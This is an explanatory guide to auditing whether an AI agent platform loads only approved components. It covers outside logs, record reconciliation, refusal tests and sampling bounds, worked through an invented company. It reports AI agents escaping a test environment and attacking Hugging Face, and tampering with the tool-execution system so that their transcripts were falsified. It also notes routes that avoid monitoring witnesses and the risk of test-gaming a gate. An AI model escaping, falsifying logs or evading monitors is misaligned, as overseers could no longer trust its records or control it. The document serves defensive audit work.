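A network proxy between the agent and the model could reveal an unapproved skill that the platform's log leaves out, because requests to the model normally include the tool descriptions and any skill instructions the agent has loaded. It wouldn't detect a hook that runs locally without involving the model.

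Dai and colleagues measured how much such a record adds. They logged model traffic and processes outside the agent program and compared this log with the program's own record. They counted anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the program's record as an invention. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. Those 84 seem to include SWE-agent's records with missing tool calls, so the rules must have made an exception for that known gap. On another set, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, which is far better than any reader did with the program's record alone.

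The model provider also receives those requests. In one set of runs, its stored copy of every call matched the researchers' log exactly. An auditor could ask for the provider's copies if the provider keeps them and will release them.

Credential issuers and receiving services are often the easiest sources for an outsider to trust, because another company may already run them for its own purposes. But their records contain the least information about the agent. A mail server may record every message but not whether "invoice-check" or an unapproved script produced it. Giving each component its own credential would help, provided the components can't read each other's credentials.

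*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing witnesses at five points that an agent has to pass through to act, including model calls, tool calls and messages to other agents. Each witness numbers the events on its channel and signs them with a key in protected hardware. If the numbers go from 41 to 43, the auditor knows a record is missing. The numbering covers only channels that have a witness, so a direct connection that avoids all five leaves no gap for the auditor to find.

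Who should keep the second record also depends on whom the auditor distrusts. A sensor run by the company's security team is independent of its programmers, but a customer who distrusts the whole company needs the second record to come from another organisation.

### Reconciling the records

Zhao's constructed example shows how an auditor can compare several sources. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records the approvals, and all outgoing mail passes through a gateway that keeps its own log.

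- For one email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's digest match in all three logs, so this email complied.
- For another, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval. This email disproves the claim.
- A third email has no approval on record, but the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao calls this case undecidable, since the approval may have been in the lost log.
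- The agent's signed log also lists three emails where the gateway lists four. The signatures are valid. The agent may have sent the extra one, or a person may have used the same account.

An auditor of components can do the same with loads instead of emails. Each load should have an identifier that also appears in the outside records, because clocks differ and several sessions may load the same skill within a second. The auditor and the operator also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, because otherwise it is tempting to explain away each difference.

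Comparing two outside sources can also give a rough estimate of how many launches neither recorded. In a hypothetical example, an operating-system sensor recorded 480 component launches in one week. A network proxy recorded 300, of which 288 were also in the sensor's record.

The sensor recorded 480 launches, including 288 of the 300 that the proxy recorded, or 96%. If the sensor also recorded 96% of all launches, there were 480 ÷ 0.96 = 500 in total. The two sources together recorded 480 + 300 − 288 = 492 different launches, so about eight appear in neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

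The calculation works only if the sources are independent, which means that the proxy's chance of seeing a launch doesn't depend on whether the sensor saw it. That condition often fails:

- Suppose there were another 100 launches in cloud sessions that neither source covers. The true total would be 600, but the estimate would still be 500.
- If the two sources mostly cover different machines, they share few launches, and the estimate is too high.
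- If 12 shared launches have identifiers that don't match, the overlap falls to 276 and the estimate rises to about 522.
- Anyone who wants to hide a component will look for a route that avoids both sources.

The auditor can therefore treat the estimate as a sign that records are incomplete, but can't use it to show that they are complete. Comparing the sources with the platform's log requires fewer assumptions. If that log lists only 470 launches and the auditor has matched the outside records correctly, at least 22 launches are missing from it, whatever the true total. The auditor can then try to identify the components involved in those launches and check whether they are in the approved set.

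### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations show how much outsiders can depend on the operator for records.

Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on two sources supplied by OpenAI: a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, although they could ask for more data and received some.

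OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

They did check whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts lacked small parts, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. This is a sensible check, but the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, so it couldn't reveal an event missing from both.

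In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the system that executes tool calls, so the transcript didn't match what had really happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. An honest operator may therefore hand over a log that its own agent has falsified.

Hugging Face had records that OpenAI didn't control. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by matching logs from an outside code sandbox the attackers had used with logs from its own platform, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

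OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

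## A worked audit of one platform

Pellam is an invented company that checks invoices for other firms. It has approved 40 components for its agent platform and tells customers that the platform runs nothing else. When one customer asks for proof, Pellam lets an outside auditor test the platform. All details about Pellam are also invented, but the auditor's method follows published guidance.

The closest model is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022), which explains how to assess eight basic security measures. One of them, application control, restricts a computer to an approved set of programs. The guide rates a simulated test, such as trying to run a test program, as "excellent" evidence. It rates reading the settings on the system itself as good evidence and a screenshot of them as fair. A written policy or a statement in an interview is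 poor evidence, so Pellam's approval policy alone would be poor evidence.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced as joint guidance from six agencies, recommends an allow list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are secure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a company doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits and that the people who manage its AI systems don't control the assessment. Pellam therefore can't just forward a report from the platform's vendor, and its platform team can't choose the tests.

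### The claim and its period

The auditor and Pellam first agree on the exact claim:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, the agent platform on Pellam's laptops and in its overnight jobs loaded only components that Pellam's reviewers had approved at the time, in the approved version and configuration. An approval stops counting 24 hours after it is withdrawn.

Without the second sentence, every withdrawal would put Pellam in breach until its machines received notice of it. They also have to define "loaded". They count a skill as loaded once any of its text reaches the model, including the name and description that many platforms read at startup. A hook or local MCP server counts as loaded when its program starts, and a remote server when its tool descriptions reach the model. A plugin counts as loaded when any of its parts does.

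The claim covers the terminal, the code editor and the overnight jobs, which run on rented cloud machines. Pellam has turned off the platform's other surfaces, and the auditor confirms this by trying to start a session on each. The Australian Signals Directorate says the assessor should document anything left out of scope, with the reason. The assessor should also get the owner's approval before running any tools on the system. Pellam can't give permission for tests on other companies' machines, so the auditor examines remote servers only from Pellam's side.

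### The approved set and the installed files

The auditor gets the approved set directly from the reviewers. If it came from the platform, a component that an administrator had quietly added to the gate's list would count as approved. The set contains 22 skills, 6 hooks, 7 local MCP servers, 2 remote MCP servers and 3 plugins. For each version in use since January, the record gives the digest, the configuration and the dates of approval and any withdrawal. The auditor also compares a few approval dates with old emails, because a backdated approval could hide a violation.

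Next the auditor recomputes the digests of the installed components, using a separate program instead of the platform's own check. Each of the 120 laptops has 38 components with local files, as does the disk image from which the overnight machines start, which makes 4,598 digests. All but three match. On three Macs, the operating system had left a hidden file in a skill's folder, so the gate had been blocking that skill and staff had reported it as broken. After Pellam deletes the files, the digests match. The auditor advises against ignoring files with that name, because someone could then hide instructions in one.

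For the two remote servers, the auditor can compute digests only of the tool descriptions.

The search also finds 17 unapproved skills in people's personal folders. They don't disprove the claim, because a skill can be on the disk without the platform ever loading it. The auditor lists them and will look for them in the records of past sessions.

### Five harmless test components

Installed files don't show whether the gate would refuse anything, so Pellam's auditor needs to test whether the control points enforce their intended boundaries. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* distinguishes this from testing whether someone can exploit an AI system.

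To test application control, the Australian Signals Directorate has assessors try to run harmless files of 14 types from folders that users can write to. If even one runs, the control is ineffective. The auditor adapts this method by preparing five test components of each of four types: skill, hook, MCP server and plugin.

| Test component | How the auditor prepares it | Expected result | Likely meaning of another result |
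| - | - | - | - |
| Approved | Reviewers approve version 2 | Runs | The platform is broken or refuses everything |
| Never approved | The same content under a new name, without approval | Refused | The gate doesn't enforce the list |
| Changed | A copy of version 2 with one byte altered | Refused | The gate compares names or version numbers |
| Revoked | A copy under a third name, which reviewers approve and later withdraw | Refused | Withdrawals don't reach the gate, or it ignores them |
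| Out of date | Version 1, which reviewers approved before version 2 replaced it | Refused | The gate accepts any version that reviewers once approved |

The audit includes an approved component because a platform that crashed whenever it tried to load anything would otherwise pass every test. All five components do the same thing, so if only the approved one runs, the others probably failed because of their approval status rather than a fault in their code.

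When a test component runs, it sends a random code to the auditor's server and writes the same code to a local file. It does nothing else. Each skill also contains a unique phrase in its description and another in its instructions, so the auditor can tell whether either text reached the model.

The reviewers approve the test components on a Thursday, and Pellam rebuilds the disk image for its overnight machines on Sunday, with the approved set included. On Tuesday the reviewers withdraw one approval for each type of component. The auditor starts testing the following Thursday, after the 24 hours have passed but before the next rebuild. If the reviewers had withdrawn the approvals before Sunday, the new image would have left out the revoked components, and the test couldn't have shown whether later withdrawals reach the overnight jobs.

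### 120 trials, observed from outside

The auditor repeats the tests for every combination of three surfaces, four component types and two policy states. In the first policy state, the platform can reach the policy service, which supplies the approved set and the list of withdrawn approvals. In the second, the auditor blocks that connection. Running five tests for each of the 24 combinations makes 120 trials, which take 20 hours at ten minutes each.

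Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, told TechTarget that many teams test agents when everything works, but far fewer test what happens when a tool fails. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. A company that follows this guidance should be able to say in advance what its gate will do during an outage. Pellam expects the same results during an outage as in normal operation, because every machine stores a copy of the approved set.

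An agent may be wrong when it reports that it couldn't use a component, so its message isn't evidence of a refusal. The auditor looks for the random code on the server, checks the machine for the local file and newly started programs, and searches the traffic to the model for the phrases. The auditor controls the sensor and network proxy that record this. Checking the server alone wouldn't be enough, since a firewall could block the message from a component that had run.

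The auditor counts a trial as a refusal only if the component had a real chance to load, nothing outside the platform indicates that it loaded, and the gate logged the refusal. If the model never asked for a component, the auditor repeats the trial with a more direct request. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise treats blocked actions as evidence and describes a gate that produces a signed, timestamped record whether it allows or blocks an action. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Example Essential Eight assessment test plan* (2025), assessors also verify that the organisation logs both allowed and blocked events centrally, and that unauthorised users can't change or delete the logs.

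### The results and one failure

Each entry in this table covers 12 trials, one for each combination of surface and component type.

| Test component | Policy service reachable | Policy service unreachable | Retest, unreachable |
| - | - | - | - |
| Approved | 12 ran | 12 ran | 12 ran |
| Never approved | 12 refused | 12 refused | 12 refused |
| Changed | 12 refused | 12 refused | 12 refused |
| **Revoked** | 12 refused | **8 refused, 4 ran** | 12 refused |
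| Out of date | 12 refused | 12 refused | 12 refused |

All four failures were in overnight jobs and had the same cause.

| Stage | What the auditor records |
| - | - |
| Failure | Overnight jobs ran the revoked skill, hook, MCP server and plugin when they couldn't reach the policy service |
| Diagnosis | The image still listed the components as approved. The gate couldn't fetch the list of withdrawals and treated the missing list as an empty one |
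| Fix | The gate refuses every component unless it has a withdrawal list less than 24 hours old. Pellam also copies a new list to the overnight machines' storage every hour |
| Retest | All 120 trials gave the expected results |

The laptops passed because they had saved a recent withdrawal list before the auditor cut the connection. The overnight machines start from a clean image each time, so they had no saved list.

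The auditor repeats all 120 trials because every surface uses the same gate, and a change meant for overnight jobs could have broken something on the laptops. The auditor also tests the gate with a withdrawal list that is 25 hours old. As expected, the gate refuses even the approved component, then runs it again once a new list arrives. The fix means that an outage of more than a day will stop Pellam's agents altogether, which Pellam accepts because of its promise to customers.

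Under Australian Signals Directorate rules, an organisation can't claim to have implemented a measure if the assessor rates any of its required controls as ineffective. By that standard, Pellam couldn't have made its claim about the gate on the day of the first test, even though 116 of the 120 trials went as expected.

The gate had the same fault throughout the period from January to June, but the fault could have let an unapproved component run only if an overnight job had tried to use a withdrawn one during an outage. The auditor needs records of past sessions to find out whether that happened.

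### Choosing past executions to examine

Pellam has two sets of records. The platform's log lists 60,000 component loads during the six months, with a digest for each. A separate security firm runs a sensor on the laptops and overnight machines, and archives the component files and settings that the platform opens. It also archives the tool descriptions for remote servers. The auditor has already matched the two sets and found no unexplained differences.

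The *Thematic review* by the FRC, the UK's accounting regulator, lists three ways to select evidence, and Pellam's auditor uses all of them: examining every item, selecting specific items and taking a sample.

1. A script compares all 60,000 digests in the platform's log with the approved set at the time of each load. It finds no mismatch, but the platform itself recorded those digests.
2. The auditor searches all the sensor's records for the 17 personal skills and for two real components whose approval Pellam withdrew in March. The personal skills never loaded, and neither of the withdrawn components loaded after the 24-hour limit.
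3. The auditor takes a random sample from the sensor's list, retrieves the archived files and settings for each load, and checks them against the approved set.

The second check covers the failure in the overnight jobs, at least where the sensor has records. The third check has to use a sample because each retrieval takes five minutes, so checking every load would take 5,000 hours.

### What a clean sample establishes

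The arithmetic is the same as for Zhou's repeated requests. If a share *p* of all loads were unapproved, *n* random loads would all be approved with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. For more than 30 cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the simpler approximation 3/*n*.

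To find the sample size for a chosen bound *p*, the auditor solves the equation for *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), and rounds up. A bound of 1% gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 clean cases. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

| Clean random cases | 95% upper bound | Unapproved loads this would allow among 60,000 | Time to check |
| - | - | - | - |
| 25 | 11.3% | About 6,800 | 2 hours |
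| 299 | 1% | About 600 | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 60 | 250 hours |

No sample can bring the upper bound on the rate of unapproved loads down to zero. An unapproved load in the sample would disprove the claim that the platform runs only approved components, but the auditor could still estimate how common such loads were. If one of 299 sampled loads were unapproved, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

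The overnight jobs account for only 1,200 of the 60,000 loads. A random sample of 299 from the whole list would include about six of them, and if all six were approved, the upper bound on the share of unapproved overnight loads would still be 39%. The auditor therefore draws 299 loads from each surface, 897 in total. Checking them takes about 75 hours, and all are approved.

The auditor also has to draw the loads individually. Checking 30 loads in each of ten sessions would be closer to checking ten independent cases than 300, and would probably miss someone who had turned off the gate in a few sessions.

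*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause that harm. When a study reports no harm, the guide suggests asking how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The thoroughness of the search also affects the auditor's bound. If the check would recognise only 80% of unapproved loads, for example because some archived settings are incomplete, the bound rises from 1% to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%.

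### When the bound doesn't apply

The formula is valid only if every load could have been sampled. Suppose the auditor had drawn the sample from the platform's log, and the log was missing all 1,200 overnight loads, every one of them unapproved. The auditor could check 2,995 loads, find nothing wrong and calculate a bound of 0.1%, although the true rate was 2%. A larger sample from the same log would still miss the overnight loads.

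*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is probably rare, but answers from only 10% reveal much less about the city. An auditor who knew that a log was missing 2% of loads could assume the worst about them and add 2% to the bound. Usually nobody knows how many are missing, which is why Pellam's auditor samples from the sensor's list. That list can have gaps too, so the bound applies only to loads the sensor recorded.

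The formula doesn't apply to the refusal tests either. After the fix, the gate refused all 96 components that it should have refused, and putting 96 into the formula gives 3.1%. That number is meaningless because the auditor chose the tests rather than drawing them at random from Pellam's real sessions. Software also tends to give the same result under the same conditions, so the auditor could have tried a never-approved skill in the terminal 299 times without learning anything about revoked components in overnight jobs.

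For the same reason, the four failures in 120 trials don't mean that the gate failed in 3.3% of real sessions. The auditor should report the chosen tests and the random sample separately, and apply the formula only to the random sample.

### The auditor's conclusion

The auditor writes:

In July 2026 we carried out 120 trials in Pellam's terminal, code editor and overnight jobs. In four of them, an overnight job that couldn't reach the policy service ran a component whose approval Pellam had withdrawn. Pellam corrected the fault, and when we repeated the trials with platform version 5.2, all 120 gave the expected result. The platform's log lists 60,000 component loads from January to June 2026, all with digests that match approved versions. We also checked 299 random loads on each surface against files and settings that a separate firm had archived, and found no unapproved component. For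 each surface taken separately, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unapproved loads is 1%, among the loads that the firm recorded. The fault in the overnight jobs existed throughout those six months, but we found no case in which it let a withdrawn component run. We could see the addresses and tool descriptions of the two remote servers, but not the programs behind them. We didn't assess whether the approved components are safe.

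The auditor writes "found no unapproved component" instead of "no unapproved component ran" because the evidence supports only the first statement. A bound of 1% would still allow about 360 unapproved loads among the terminal's 36,000. Comparing all 60,000 digests makes that many unlikely, but only if the platform recorded the true digests. A customer who needs stronger evidence could pay for a larger sample or ask Pellam to add hardware attestation.

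"No visibility" is one of the Australian Signals Directorate's standard outcomes, for cases where the assessor couldn't see enough of a control to judge it. Reporting that outcome is better than leaving the remote servers out of the report, because readers might then assume the servers had passed.

The conclusion needs its last sentence because approval doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Pellam might prefer to advertise that an auditor has "verified that our agents run only approved components". The guide advises the two sides to agree during planning on how each may use and market the report, and Pellam's auditor should rule out such wording then.

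### When to repeat the audit

The refusal tests apply to one version of the platform with one policy on three surfaces. This table shows what Pellam should repeat when the version, the policy or the surfaces change.

| Event | What to repeat |
| - | - |
| Update to the platform or gate | All refusal tests |
| Change to the policy or how machines receive it | All refusal tests, with the policy service reachable and unreachable |
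| New surface | Every test on that surface, and a check that the sensor covers it |
| New type of component | Tests of that type on every surface |
| New image for the overnight machines | The overnight tests, including a withdrawal after the rebuild |
| New or updated approved component | The comparison of installed digests |

The audit also needs to be repeated periodically, even if nobody knows of a change. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. FedRAMP's review of the list of authorised programs is quarterly. *Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, addresses testing and ongoing monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

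If the platform updates every week, hiring an auditor each time would be impractical. Pellam can turn the 120 trials into a script that runs after every update and blocks the new version if any result is wrong. AWS describes a similar practice at its highest maturity level, where companies continuously validate their tool controls with simulated attacks and automatic checks for changed settings.

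The script should create test components with new names and contents each time. Otherwise somebody could program the gate to refuse the old ones, perhaps just to silence an annoying alarm, and the gate would pass the tests even if it refused nothing else. At the next annual audit, the auditor can rerun some of the scripted trials by hand, starting with revoked components in overnight jobs, and compare the results with Pellam's.
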